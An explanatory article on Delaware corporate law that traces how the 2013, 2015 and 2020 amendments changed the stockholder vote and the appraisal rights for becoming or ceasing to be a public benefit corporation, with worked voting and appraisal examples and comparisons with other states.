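# Delaware's 2020 amendments on entering and leaving public benefit corporation status

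## What a public benefit corporation is and how its charter is changed

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a Delaware for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' profit and the interests of other people the company affects. In most other respects it is an ordinary company, and it issues shares, can pay dividends and can list on a stock exchange.

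House Bill 341, signed by Delaware's governor on 16 July 2020, lowered the stockholder vote required to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), or to stop being one, from two-thirds of the outstanding stock to a majority. According to the bill's synopsis in Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020), it also ended special appraisal rights. These rights had allowed stockholders who had not voted for their company to become a PBC to have a court set the fair value of their shares and to collect it in cash. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, are both Delaware PBCs, so these rules affect how either company could drop the public benefit in its charter.

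### Charter, directors and stockholders

Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. Section 102 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) sets the charter's minimum contents: the company's name, an address in Delaware, its purposes, and the number and classes of shares it may issue. A conventional corporation, meaning a Delaware for-profit corporation that is not a public benefit corporation (PBC), can state its purpose simply as engaging in any lawful act or activity. Founders can add other provisions, such as a requirement that certain decisions win a larger vote than the DGCL requires.

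Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, gives the job of running the company to the board of directors and the managers who work under its direction, not to the stockholders who own the shares. The stockholders' main power is to elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. A few large decisions, including changes to the charter, need the consent of both the board and the stockholders. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*.

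Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, for example by giving one class of stock ten votes a share and another class one. When a charter does this, Section 212(a), in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, treats every reference to a majority of the stock as a majority of the votes. A founder who owns a tenth of the shares, at ten votes each, therefore has more votes than all the other stockholders combined if their shares carry one vote each.

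### What sections 362 and 365(a) require

The rules specific to PBCs are in one short subchapter of the DGCL, *Public Benefit Corporations*. The rest of the DGCL also applies to PBCs, except where that subchapter sets additional or different requirements.

Under Section 362, a PBC is a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". The heading of its charter must state that it is a PBC, and its statement of purposes must identify at least one specific benefit that it will promote, called its stated public benefit. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The statute's examples include artistic, religious, medical and technological effects, but other kinds also qualify.

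Some PBCs state their public benefits in broad terms. Lemonade, an insurer, committed to selling insurance with charitable giving as "a core feature". Vital Farms, a food company, listed six benefits, including "bringing joy to our customers" and "forging an enduring profitable business", according to Littenberg, Oldshue and colleagues in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. The commitment to a profitable business seems unlikely to rule out any decision. In *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, the law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020) collected the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and concluded that most were too vague to have legal force.

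A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and standards for that report, and the company need not publish it unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

Under the balancing requirement in section 365(a), the board must manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit.

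Suppose a PBC makes water filters, and its stated public benefit is wider access to safe drinking water in rural areas. Management proposes to close the company's older factory and move production to a cheaper site, which would save $4 million a year. Stockholders would gain, and the company could serve its public benefit by using part of the savings to lower prices and bring filters to more rural homes. But 200 people would lose their jobs in a town with few other employers, which would also hurt the town. The board might approve the closure, reject it, or keep the factory open for two more years while the staff look for other work, giving up $8 million in savings. Section 365(a) does not rank or weight these interests, so a board that had considered all of them could defend any of the three decisions. A board that considered only the $4 million would not have met the section's requirements.

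Section 365(b) gives the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) wide discretion when they balance competing interests. They satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The PBC provisions create no duty to factory workers affected by the decision, and only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

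Sources disagree about how far this departs from a conventional corporation. *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023), by B Lab, the nonprofit that campaigned for the new form, presents traditional corporate law as giving directors a single duty, to maximize stockholder value, and the benefit corporation as a way out of it. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon doubt that the law was ever so strict. They also argue that stockholders keep their power in a PBC because they still elect the board, so the social commitment is "only as strong as the willingness of its shareholders" to value something besides profit. This argument is especially relevant to charter changes, because the stated public benefit may reduce stockholders' returns and their votes can help remove it.

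### PBCs, B Corps and nonprofits

PBC status is easy to confuse with B Corp certification, which B Lab grants to companies that meet its own standards of social and environmental performance. Companies must recertify periodically to keep the label. Limited liability companies and cooperatives can qualify as well as corporations. More than 10,700 companies in 104 countries were certified in 2026, according to McGraw Hill's *The Benefit Corporation Movement at 20* (2026).

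PBC status, by contrast, is a legal form. A company acquires it through the wording of its charter, and no outside body has to test how the company performs, so a company can be a PBC without applying to B Lab. PBC status and B Corp certification overlap because B Lab requires a legal commitment to people other than stockholders and, in states that have a benefit corporation law, expects a corporation to make that commitment by adopting the legal form. A limited liability company can be a B Corp without being a PBC. Most states call the legal form a "benefit corporation", while in New York and California "public benefit corporation" can mean a different kind of body, such as a nonprofit.

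A PBC is a for-profit corporation, not a nonprofit, and its stockholders can collect dividends and sell their shares at a gain. A nonprofit has no owners and no shares that carry a claim on its profits. Delaware lets nonprofits organize as nonstock corporations, which have members instead of stockholders. Section 363 of the DGCL prohibits a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC.

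### Where the form came from

The idea for the benefit corporation grew out of Jay Coen Gilbert and Bart Houlahan's sale of their apparel company, AND1, in 2005. The new owners dismantled its fair-labor practices, community commitments and employee benefits, which nothing in AND1's legal structure had protected, as McGraw Hill recounts. In 2006 the two men and Andrew Kassoy founded B Lab, which drafted a model benefit corporation law and urged state legislatures to pass it.

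Maryland was the first state to pass a benefit corporation law. Its governor signed the bill, which B Lab had drafted with the corporate lawyer William H. Clark Jr., on 13 April 2010, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Maryland’s Benefit Corporation*. Under the law, as described in the Maryland General Assembly's analysis, *Corporations* (2010), a benefit corporation had to pursue a general public benefit, meaning a material, positive impact on society and the environment, and measure that impact against a third party's standard. It also had to report every year to its stockholders, and on its website if it had one.

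Delaware followed in 2013 with a less demanding law. A Delaware PBC chooses its own specific benefit, reports half as often, and need not use a third-party standard. The bill passed without opposing votes, Governor Jack Markell signed it on 17 July, and companies could use the form from 1 August, according to Delaware News' *Governor Markell Signs Public Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013). Delaware's choices are unusually influential because many of the largest American businesses are incorporated there. All three of the publicly traded PBCs that Fisch and Davidoff Solomon counted in October 2020 were Delaware companies.

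AND1's new owners had ended its founders' policies. Whether a PBC's stated public benefit can survive a similar change in ownership depends largely on how hard it is to amend the charter.

### How a Delaware charter changes

A company ordinarily becomes a PBC by amending its charter to add the required terms, and stops being one by amending it to remove them. Section 242(a), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, allows a corporation to change its purposes this way, and section 242(b) sets the procedure.

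To amend the charter, the board first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. It then either calls a special meeting of the stockholders or puts the amendment on the agenda of the next annual meeting. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves. Open Casebook stresses in its account of section 242 that a charter amendment of this kind needs the agreement of both the board and the stockholders.

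Stockholders normally receive between 10 and 60 days' notice of the meeting. The amendment passes if holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote support it, and the company then files a certificate of amendment with the Secretary of State. The process can be faster when a few stockholders hold enough votes to pass the amendment. Unless the charter forbids it, section 228 allows them to approve the amendment by signing written consents, without a meeting or advance notice to the other stockholders.

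Unless the charter requires more, a majority of the outstanding stock must approve a charter amendment. If the amendment would adversely change the powers, preferences or special rights of one class of stock, a majority of that class must also approve it separately. A charter can require a supermajority vote, such as two-thirds or 90%, and under section 242(b)(4) only that same higher vote can remove the requirement.

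The default vote requires a majority of the outstanding shares, which is harder to win than a majority of the votes cast. Outstanding shares are all the shares that the company has issued and that stockholders still hold, whether or not they are voted. Votes cast are only the votes for and against. Suppose a company has 100 million outstanding shares with one vote each, and holders of 70 million take part in a vote on an amendment, with 40 million in favor and 30 million against. The amendment has a majority of the votes cast. It also has a majority of the shares present at the meeting, which is the usual test for ordinary business under section 216. But it fails under section 242(b), because 40 million is less than half of 100 million. The 30 million shares that were not voted have the same effect as votes against. At that turnout, the amendment would need the support of just over 71% of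 the shares taking part.

Delaware applies a votes-cast test to a narrow group of charter amendments. Under section 242(d), a company with listed shares can change its number of authorized shares, or combine its existing shares into fewer, if more votes are cast for the change than against it. In a case before the Delaware Courts, a plaintiff contended that a company had told its stockholders this test applied to a share increase, when its charter required a majority of all the outstanding voting power. The Delaware General Assembly has since addressed such charter terms in *House Bill No. 353* (2026), which took effect on 1 August 2026. The bill did not alter the vote for changing a company's purposes, so adding or deleting a stated public benefit still requires a majority of the outstanding stock.

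A merger can also bring about this change. Under section 251 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a merger agreement can replace the surviving company's entire charter. It can also convert the stockholders' shares into shares of another company or into cash. A PBC's stockholders could therefore end up with stock in a conventional corporation, or with no stock. The merger ordinarily needs the approval of the board and, again, of the holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote.

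## The stockholder vote to become or stop being a PBC, 2013 to 2020

From 1 August 2013 to 16 July 2020, section 363 of the DGCL required a supermajority of the outstanding stock to approve a company with investors becoming a PBC or ceasing to be one. *Senate Bill No. 47*, the 2013 act that created the PBC, introduced that section. *Senate Bill No. 75* (2015) revised the voting requirements, and section 17 of *House Bill No. 341* (2020) repealed them.

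| | From 1 August 2013 | From 1 August 2015 | From 16 July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To become a PBC | 90% of each class of stock, voting or nonvoting | Two-thirds of the outstanding stock entitled to vote | Majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote |
| To stop being a PBC | Two-thirds of each class, voting or nonvoting | Two-thirds of the outstanding stock entitled to vote | Majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote |
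| To change the stated public benefit | Two-thirds of each class, voting or nonvoting | Two-thirds of the outstanding stock entitled to vote | Majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote |
| Stake that can block an exit | Just over one-third of any class | Just over one-third of the voting stock | Half of the voting stock |

The 2020 column shows the default vote, and a company's charter can require more.

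### The 2013 rule

Under the first version of section 363(a), a conventional corporation needed the approval of 90% of the outstanding shares of each class of its stock to become a PBC. Under section 363(c), a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of each class to give up its status. Both rules went further than the usual procedure in section 242(b), because they gave a vote to nonvoting stock and counted every class separately.

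Counting each class separately could give a very small class a veto. Suppose a company had 10 million voting shares and 1,000 nonvoting shares issued to employees. Holders of 101 employee shares, about 0.001% of the company's stock, could have stopped it from becoming a PBC even if every voting share supported the change. If the company was already a PBC, holders of 334 employee shares could have kept it one.

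Founders could avoid the 90% vote by putting a public benefit in the company's original charter. Section 363 also did not apply until the company had received payment for some of its stock, so founders could add or remove the benefit freely before then. The rule mainly burdened companies that already had investors.

Section 363 covered mergers as well as charter amendments. A conventional corporation needed the 90% vote for a merger that would give its stockholders shares in a PBC or a similar entity, including one formed under another state's law. A PBC needed the two-thirds vote for a merger that would give its stockholders shares in a corporation that was not a PBC and whose charter did not contain the same public benefit provisions.

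The merger rule for PBCs applied only if the stockholders would receive shares or other equity interests in the other company, so a merger for cash alone needed only the ordinary majority. The buyer would then own all of the PBC's stock and could supply any vote needed to delete the public benefit. If the buyer paid in cash, the two-thirds rule therefore offered little protection against a sale like that of AND1, whose new owners dismantled its founders' policies. The General Assembly kept this wording until it repealed the rule.

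### What changed in 2015

From 1 August 2015, becoming a PBC and ceasing to be one each required approval by two-thirds of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. The threshold for becoming a PBC had been 90%. The threshold for leaving was already two-thirds, but the company now counted all its voting stock together and excluded its nonvoting stock.

The 2015 change made leaving easier for some companies. For example, a PBC might have 6 million common shares and 3 million preferred shares, each with one vote. Under the 2013 rule, it needed 4 million common votes and 2 million preferred votes to give up its status, so holders of just over 1 million preferred shares could block the change. Under the 2015 rule, it needed any 6 million of the 9 million votes. The common stockholders could therefore approve the change on their own, unless the charter gave the preferred stock its own vote or the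 amendment also adversely changed the preferred stock's rights.

In the bill's synopsis, the General Assembly gave no reason for the new vote requirements and described the amendments to the two sections only as meant "to change the approval required". The bill also let a PBC leave the words "public benefit corporation" or an abbreviation out of its name, so a company no longer had to change its name when it became a PBC.

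The 2013 act required a 90% vote to become a PBC and a two-thirds vote to stop being one. The 2015 act therefore lowered the barrier to becoming a PBC by much more than the barrier to leaving. Some accounts misstate the earlier exit rule. In *Amendments to the DGCL*, Williams (2015), who headed the corporate department at the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, wrote that both changes had required 90% of each class.

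### What the General Assembly repealed in 2020

House Bill 341 struck out all of section 363 except its ban on mergers between PBCs and nonprofit nonstock corporations. Once the special rules were gone, the default majority vote applied, under section 242(b) for charter amendments and section 251 for most mergers.

That is still the law. The Delaware Code lists the acts that have changed each section, and the last one listed for section 363 is the 2020 act. Since then, the General Assembly has amended other parts of the DGCL, lowering the vote that listed companies need to increase their authorized shares in 2023 and rewriting the rules on transactions with controlling stockholders in 2025. The most recent amendments, in the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), changed sections 242, 275 and 312, which deal with charter amendments, dissolution and the revival of nonstock corporations.

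### Changing the public benefit without leaving

Old section 363(c) also required a two-thirds vote for a PBC to "delete or amend" the charter provision that named its public benefit, even if it intended to remain a PBC. A PBC needed the same vote to change or drop charter promises made under section 366(c), which allows a PBC to promise that it will report to stockholders more often than every two years, make its reports public, use an outside standard to judge its performance, or obtain outside certification.

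The 2020 repeal removed the two-thirds vote requirement for all of these changes. The synopsis of House Bill 341 mentions only conversions, meaning amendments and mergers that turn a conventional corporation or its shares into a PBC or PBC shares, or the reverse. Only the bill's struck-out text shows that the repeal also covers changes to the stated public benefit. The law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* explains that amendments to a PBC's benefit and reporting provisions now need only a majority vote unless the charter states otherwise.

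The board of the PBC that makes water filters could propose replacing the company's stated public benefit, wider access to safe drinking water in rural areas, with support for the arts in the city where it is headquartered. Until July 2020, holders of two-thirds of the voting stock would have had to agree. Now a majority is enough. The company would remain a PBC, because its charter would still name a specific public benefit, and it could keep "PBC" in its name. Its directors would still have to consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, who might include its rural customers, but they would no longer have to promote rural access to safe drinking water.

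For a stockholder who invested because of the water commitment, this amendment could matter as much as a decision to leave PBC status. It might also attract less attention because the company would keep the same legal form.

The old rule had its own drawbacks. It applied to any amendment of the benefit provision, including one that strengthened it, so a PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of the stock even to replace a vague benefit with a precise one. It also did not cover reporting and certification promises in a PBC's bylaws. Section 366(c) allows a PBC to put those promises there instead of in its charter, but old section 363(c) applied only to charter amendments.

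### How many shares can block an exit

Suppose a PBC has 120 million outstanding shares with one vote each. From 2015 to 2020, it needed 80 million votes to end its PBC status, so holders of just over 40 million shares, or just over one-third, could block the change. It now needs just over 60 million votes, and opponents need 60 million shares, or half, to be sure of blocking it.

In practice, a smaller stake can block the amendment because unvoted shares and abstentions count against it under either rule. So do broker non-votes, which are shares a broker holds for a client and cannot vote on the matter without the client's instructions. Opponents "can simply do nothing", as the Delaware judge Laster (2024) wrote in *Salama v. Simon*, a case about the vote needed to amend a charter.

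If holders of 80% of the PBC's shares vote, they cast 96 million votes. The old rule required 80 million votes in favor, or 83.3% of those cast, so opponents could defeat the amendment with slightly more than 16 million votes. The present rule requires just over 60 million votes in favor, or 62.5%, so opponents now need 36 million.

The same calculation works for any turnout: divide the required fraction of the outstanding stock by the fraction that votes.

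| Share of outstanding stock that votes | Votes cast needed under the two-thirds rule | Votes cast needed under the majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | Just over 50% |
| 90% | 74.1% | 55.6% |
| 80% | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 95.2% | 71.4% |
| 60% | Cannot pass | 83.3% |

Low turnout was therefore a serious obstacle under the old rule. If holders of less than two-thirds of the stock voted, the amendment failed even if they all supported it. A company with many small stockholders who rarely vote could have been unable to become or stop being a PBC.

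Turnout matters much less for a company with one dominant stockholder. Between 2015 and 2020, a founder with 55% of the votes could not end the company's PBC status alone. The founder needed support from stockholders with at least another 11.7% of the votes, or about 26% of the votes the founder did not control. Since July 2020, the founder has been able to meet the stockholder vote requirement alone, and can do so by written consent unless the charter forbids it.

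Shares with extra votes lower the necessary investment further. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs one-sixth of the company's shares (16.7%) for two-thirds of the votes, and just over one-eleventh (9.1%) for a majority.

The board must still propose the amendment, but a stockholder with most of the votes can usually replace directors who refuse. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* that Delaware courts presume such a stockholder controls the company and, in certain circumstances, owes fiduciary duties. The other stockholders might be able to sue if that stockholder misused its control, but they could no longer defeat the amendment with their votes.

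The repeal ended the guaranteed veto of stockholders with more than one-third but less than half of the votes. A foundation with 40%, for example, could once have preserved a PBC's status and stated public benefit by itself, but now needs other stockholders to vote against the change or not vote. A founder with 55% could block an exit under either rule.

### The effect on existing PBCs

Under Section 22 of House Bill 341, the repeal of the voting rules took effect when the governor signed the bill on 16 July 2020. The repeal also applied to existing PBCs. A PBC formed in 2014 or 2018 lost the statutory two-thirds rule that day without a charter amendment or a stockholder vote.

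Section 24 delayed the repeal only for appraisal rights in mergers. Suppose a conventional corporation agreed on 1 July 2020 to a merger that would turn its shares into PBC shares, and its stockholders voted in September. A majority could approve the merger, even though the company signed the agreement while the two-thirds rule was in force. Stockholders who qualified for the old appraisal rights would keep them.

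Section 394 of the DGCL, *Reserved power of State to amend or repeal chapter*, gives the General Assembly the power to change the rules for existing companies. It lets the legislature amend or repeal the DGCL "at the pleasure of the General Assembly", and it makes the DGCL and all later amendments part of every corporation's charter, except where they are inapplicable and inappropriate to the corporation's objects. The 2019 Delaware Code contained the same language, so this power was already part of every PBC's charter when the General Assembly passed House Bill 341. Someone who bought PBC stock in 2018 had the benefit of the two-thirds rule only as long as the legislature kept it.

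Section 394 preserves remedies for liabilities that a corporation or its officers have already incurred. If a PBC had wrongly treated a 2019 amendment as passed with only 60% of the vote, the repeal would not have taken away a stockholder's existing remedy. But the repeal changed the vote required for any later amendment.

The Delaware Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Rutledge* supports this reading, although the case did not involve PBC votes. A stockholder had challenged a 2025 law that made it harder to win suits over certain transactions with controlling stockholders, including transactions completed before the law passed. The court upheld the law, explaining that a vested right must be more than "a mere expectation based upon an anticipated continuance of the existing law". A PBC stockholder who objected to the 2020 repeal of the voting rules would seem to have a weaker case than the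 *Rutledge* plaintiff, because the repeal affected only future decisions, not the legal treatment of a completed deal.

After the 2020 amendments, a PBC kept the two-thirds vote only if its own charter required it. Otherwise, the default vote applied. Founders had little reason to include this requirement in a charter before 2020, because the DGCL already imposed it on every PBC.

A charter provision that merely followed the old statute's wording could also cause disputes. In *Salama v. Simon*, the charter of Tilray Brands, a cannabis and beverage company, allowed an increase in authorized shares with the approval of a majority of all the outstanding voting power, language close to the DGCL's at the time. After the 2023 amendments lowered the default vote for listed companies, a stockholder argued that Tilray's charter had kept the higher one. Laster found that argument reasonable but ruled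 for the company, concluding that the provision, which was older than the new law, served only to remove a separate vote by each class.

A charter that plainly required two-thirds of the stock to delete a public benefit would be in a stronger position than Tilray's. Tilray's provision had another purpose under the DGCL, which a PBC's two-thirds requirement would not, and the 2023 law, unlike the 2020 amendments, contained its own test for when a charter overrides the new default. The case is a better guide to a charter that only refers to "the vote required by section 363" or repeats the statute in passing, because a court might read that language as a description of the old law, not as a separate commitment to keep it.

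### The two-thirds rule in other states

Almost all states with benefit corporation laws required a two-thirds vote when Delaware repealed its own requirement, according to Goodwin. The states differ in how they count the votes.

Texas has a rule similar to the one Delaware had from 2015 to 2020. The Texas Business Organizations Code's *Certain Amendments, Mergers, Exchanges, and Conversions; Voter Approval Required* requires a conventional corporation to get approval from the owners of two-thirds of the outstanding shares entitled to vote before it can become a PBC. Shareholders vote by class only where other parts of Texas law require it.

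In Vermont, a company that wants to become a benefit corporation, or stop being one, needs two-thirds of all the votes that its outstanding shares are entitled to cast, or a higher vote if its charter sets one. If any class is entitled to vote as a group, two-thirds of each voting group must also approve. The notice of the stockholder meeting for either vote must include the board's reasons for the proposal and its expected effect. Delaware's old section 363 set a vote but did not require the board to give such an explanation.

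Connecticut and Arkansas are stricter. Both define a "minimum status vote" as two-thirds of every class or series, regardless of any limits the charter places on that class's voting rights. This resembles Delaware's exit rule from 2013 to 2015. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces both states' definitions.

These differences can decide the result. The company with 6 million common and 3 million preferred shares would need at least 4 million common votes and 2 million preferred votes to meet the Connecticut or Arkansas standard. In Delaware it now needs just over 4.5 million votes from any combination of stockholders, so the common stockholders could approve the change without any preferred votes.

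California also requires a minimum status vote to end benefit corporation status, and its Corporations Code lets dissenting stockholders make the company buy their shares at fair market value. Delaware's section 363 never gave a PBC's stockholders a similar right when the company gave up its status.

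## Appraisal rights, which covered only companies becoming PBCs

The special appraisal rights that Delaware repealed in 2020 applied only when a conventional corporation became a PBC. They let stockholders collect a court-set price for their shares in cash. The PBC rules never gave this right to stockholders of a PBC that gave up its status, although some law firms' summaries of the 2020 amendments suggest they did.

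### How appraisal works

Appraisal is mainly a remedy for stockholders who oppose a merger. The current Section 262 of the DGCL sets out the procedure. To qualify, a stockholder must hold the shares when demanding appraisal and keep them until the merger takes effect. The stockholder may abstain or vote against the merger, but must not vote for it or consent to it in writing.

The company must tell stockholders at least 20 days before the meeting that they can seek appraisal. A stockholder who wants it must send the company a written demand before the vote. Voting against the merger does not count as a demand. If the majority approves the merger by written consent, without a meeting, the other stockholders have 20 days after the company notifies them to demand appraisal. Since the Delaware General Assembly's *Delaware SB273* (2022) took effect, people who own shares through a broker have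 been able to make the demand themselves. Before that, the broker or other holder of record had to make it for them.

Once the merger takes effect, stockholders who have demanded appraisal can no longer vote their shares or collect new dividends on them. They have 60 days to accept the merger terms instead, unless they have already gone to court. Within 120 days, either the company or a dissenting stockholder can petition the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes. If nobody files a petition by then, all the stockholders lose their right to appraisal.

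The court then decides what the shares were worth. It considers all relevant factors but leaves out any value arising from the "accomplishment or expectation" of the merger. It orders the company to pay that amount with interest, normally at 5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's discount rate, compounded quarterly. The company can limit the interest by paying part of the amount early.

Appraisal protects minority stockholders by letting them make the company buy their shares at a price set by a court, so the majority cannot force them to accept whatever the shares are worth after a change. This matters most in a private company, whose stockholders may have no other buyer. It is also a serious risk for a company short of cash, which must pay even if the change brought in no money. The company does not learn the price until the court rules, usually long after the change has taken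 effect.

### Whom old section 363(b) covered

The 2013 act extended this procedure from mergers to one kind of charter amendment. As enacted, section 363(b) gave appraisal rights to any stockholder "of a corporation that is not a public benefit corporation" if the company added a public benefit to its charter or entered a merger that would turn its shares into shares of a PBC or similar entity. Stockholders had these rights only if they had not voted for the change or consented to it in writing.

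The court had to value the shares without counting the effect of becoming a PBC, so a stockholder who expected the public benefit to reduce profits could collect a price that didn't reflect that reduction. The wording also covered holders of nonvoting stock, who in 2015 had lost their vote on becoming a PBC but kept their appraisal rights.

Section 363(b) did not cover stockholders of a PBC, because their company already had that status. Two other provisions support this reading. Section 363(c), which set the vote for giving up PBC status, did not mention appraisal. The 2013 act also added section 262(b)(4), which applied the appraisal procedure to charter amendments under section 363(a), the rule for becoming a PBC, but not to those under section 363(c).

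Just before the repeal, the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) still limited these appraisal rights to stockholders of companies becoming PBCs. In its synopsis of House Bill 341, the Delaware General Assembly described the lower vote as applying to both entering and leaving PBC status, but it listed only two transactions that would lose appraisal rights: amendments that turn a conventional corporation into a PBC, and mergers that turn conventional shares into PBC shares.

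Both before and after July 2020, therefore, an investor who bought shares in a PBC because of its mission had no special right to cash if the company dropped that mission by charter amendment. The DGCL had protected that investor by requiring a two-thirds vote, but the 2020 amendments removed this requirement. Investors who opposed a conventional corporation's plan to become a PBC lost both the two-thirds vote requirement and their appraisal rights.

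Offering appraisal only when a company became a PBC makes some sense if appraisal is meant to protect the financial value of shares. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020), the original hurdles were meant to protect stockholders largely because a PBC's directors must balance several interests, while a conventional corporation's directors must maximize value for stockholders. Stockholders might therefore earn less when their company becomes a PBC and more when it stops being one. An exit can also hurt investors who care about the company's mission, but a court would find it hard to include that loss in the price of a share. Still, a cash payment would have let those investors move their money to another PBC, and the prospect of paying it might have discouraged some boards from proposing an exit.

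A PBC can create such a right itself. Section 262(c) lets any corporation's charter give stockholders appraisal rights when the charter is amended, so a PBC could promise to cash out those who oppose dropping its stated public benefit. But that promise would be a charter provision too, and by default a majority could delete it. Founders who wanted it to last would need a charter lock, a term that requires a higher vote or a particular holder's consent to change certain provisions.

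### How some law firms described the right as applying both ways

Two law firms made this mistake within a week of the governor's signature. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) says in its opening paragraph that the amendments ended appraisal rights for a conversion "to or from a PBC", but later correctly describes section 363(b) as covering stockholders of conventional corporations.

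Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020) at first correctly mentions appraisal rights only for companies that convert to a PBC or merge with one. The error comes later, in bullet points that closely follow the bill's synopsis. The bullet point on voting uses "and vice versa" to cover companies leaving PBC status, which is accurate. The one on appraisal repeats the phrase, although the synopsis mentions appraisal only for companies becoming PBCs. The article also attributes the whole appraisal right to section 363(b)(2), although that paragraph covered only mergers and section 363(b)(1) covered charter amendments.

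Even Richards, Layton & Finger, which explained section 363(b) correctly in its main discussion, wrote in its background paragraph that the 2015 act had limited appraisal rights on conversion "to or from" PBC status. Five years earlier, Williams, of the same firm, had correctly connected the right to "a corporation becoming a public benefit corporation". The mistake is easy to make because section 363 contained both the appraisal rule and the voting rules, which did apply in both directions. It leaves readers thinking that in 2020 mission-minded investors lost a right to cash that they had never had.

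### The market-out exception

Section 262 ordinarily denies appraisal when a company's shares trade on a national stock exchange or have more than 2,000 record holders. The usual reason for this market-out exception is that stockholders can sell on the market instead. In 2013 the General Assembly provided that the exception would not apply to companies becoming PBCs, so even a large listed company could have faced appraisal claims.

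The Delaware General Assembly added a market-out exception to section 363(b) in 2015. It applied to charter amendments that boards approved, and merger agreements that companies signed, on or after 1 August of that year. Under the exception, a listed company could become a PBC by charter amendment without triggering appraisal rights. In a merger, the exception applied only if stockholders would receive only listed or widely held shares, plus cash for any fractional shares.

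| Change made by charter amendment | 2013 rule | 2015 rule | Since 16 July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company becomes a PBC | Appraisal | Appraisal | No appraisal |
| Listed company becomes a PBC | Appraisal | No appraisal | No appraisal |
| PBC gives up its status | No appraisal | No appraisal | No appraisal |

The table assumes that the private company has no more than 2,000 holders of record and that no company's charter grants appraisal rights of its own.

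Stockholders who sell on the market may get less than they would in an appraisal. If other investors also expect a public benefit to reduce profits, the share price may fall as soon as the company announces its plan, and a court would have left that fall out of its valuation. But a listed company's stockholders could at least sell, and the exception spared the company potentially large appraisal payments. Private companies could still owe those payments until 2020.

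### What appraisal could cost a private company

Suppose that in 2018 a private company worth $500 million, with one class of voting stock, asked its stockholders to approve an amendment making it a PBC. Holders of 88% of the stock voted in favor, while the holders of the other 12% opposed the amendment and demanded appraisal on time. If the court also valued the company at $500 million, the company would owe the opposing holders $60 million in cash.

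The company would also owe interest. With a discount rate of 4%, the usual rate would be 9% a year, or about $5.6 million on $60 million after one year. If the court decided that the company had really been worth $600 million, the payment would be $72 million before interest. It could also be smaller, because some stockholders might miss the deadline or withdraw their demands. The amendment would not have raised any money, so a company with $30 million in the bank would have to borrow, sell assets or find new investors. Richards, Layton & Finger wrote that few private companies were willing to take that risk.

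The most this company might have to pay in appraisal claims depended on the vote required. The 2013 rule required 90% support, so opposition from 12% of the stock would have defeated the amendment. If the amendment passed, holders of no more than 10% of each class could claim appraisal, for at most $50 million. In 2015 the General Assembly lowered the required vote to two-thirds, which raised the maximum to about $167 million because a third of the stock could now be on the losing side. A majority vote combined with the old appraisal right would have raised it to almost $250 million.

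If the same company had already been a PBC and had given up that status by charter amendment, its dissenting stockholders would have had no appraisal rights under the DGCL in any of these periods.

### Appraisal in mergers

The repeal of section 363(b) did not affect the ordinary appraisal rights in section 262. These apply to many mergers, whether a conventional corporation's stockholders end up with PBC shares or a PBC's stockholders end up with conventional ones. Whether stockholders have these rights depends on the type of merger, how widely held their shares are, and what they receive in exchange.

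When a private PBC merges into a conventional corporation, stockholders who do not vote for the merger can generally demand appraisal. Holders of a listed PBC's shares generally can if the buyer pays them in cash, but not if they receive stock in the surviving company, or listed or widely held stock in another one. Even then, the court will generally dismiss claims over listed shares unless stockholders seek appraisal for more than 1% of the class or for shares worth more than $1 million at the merger price.

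In a cash merger, appraisal lets a mission-minded investor dispute the price, but not stop the sale or preserve the stated public benefit.

A company that only wants to change its status therefore has good reason to use a charter amendment. Suppose a founder holds 55% of the votes and shares in a private PBC worth $500 million. If the board proposes an amendment ending its PBC status, the founder can approve it and the company owes the other stockholders nothing. If the company instead made the same change by merging with a new conventional corporation, holders of the other 45% could demand appraisal of shares worth $225 million.

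### Conversions to another type of entity

Section 266 of the DGCL allows a Delaware corporation to convert to a limited liability company, a partnership, a trust, or a corporation formed under the law of another state or country. Lawyers often also say that a company "converts" to or from PBC status, but a PBC that becomes a conventional Delaware corporation remains a Delaware corporation. It therefore does not need section 266, and its stockholders do not get the appraisal rights that come with that section.

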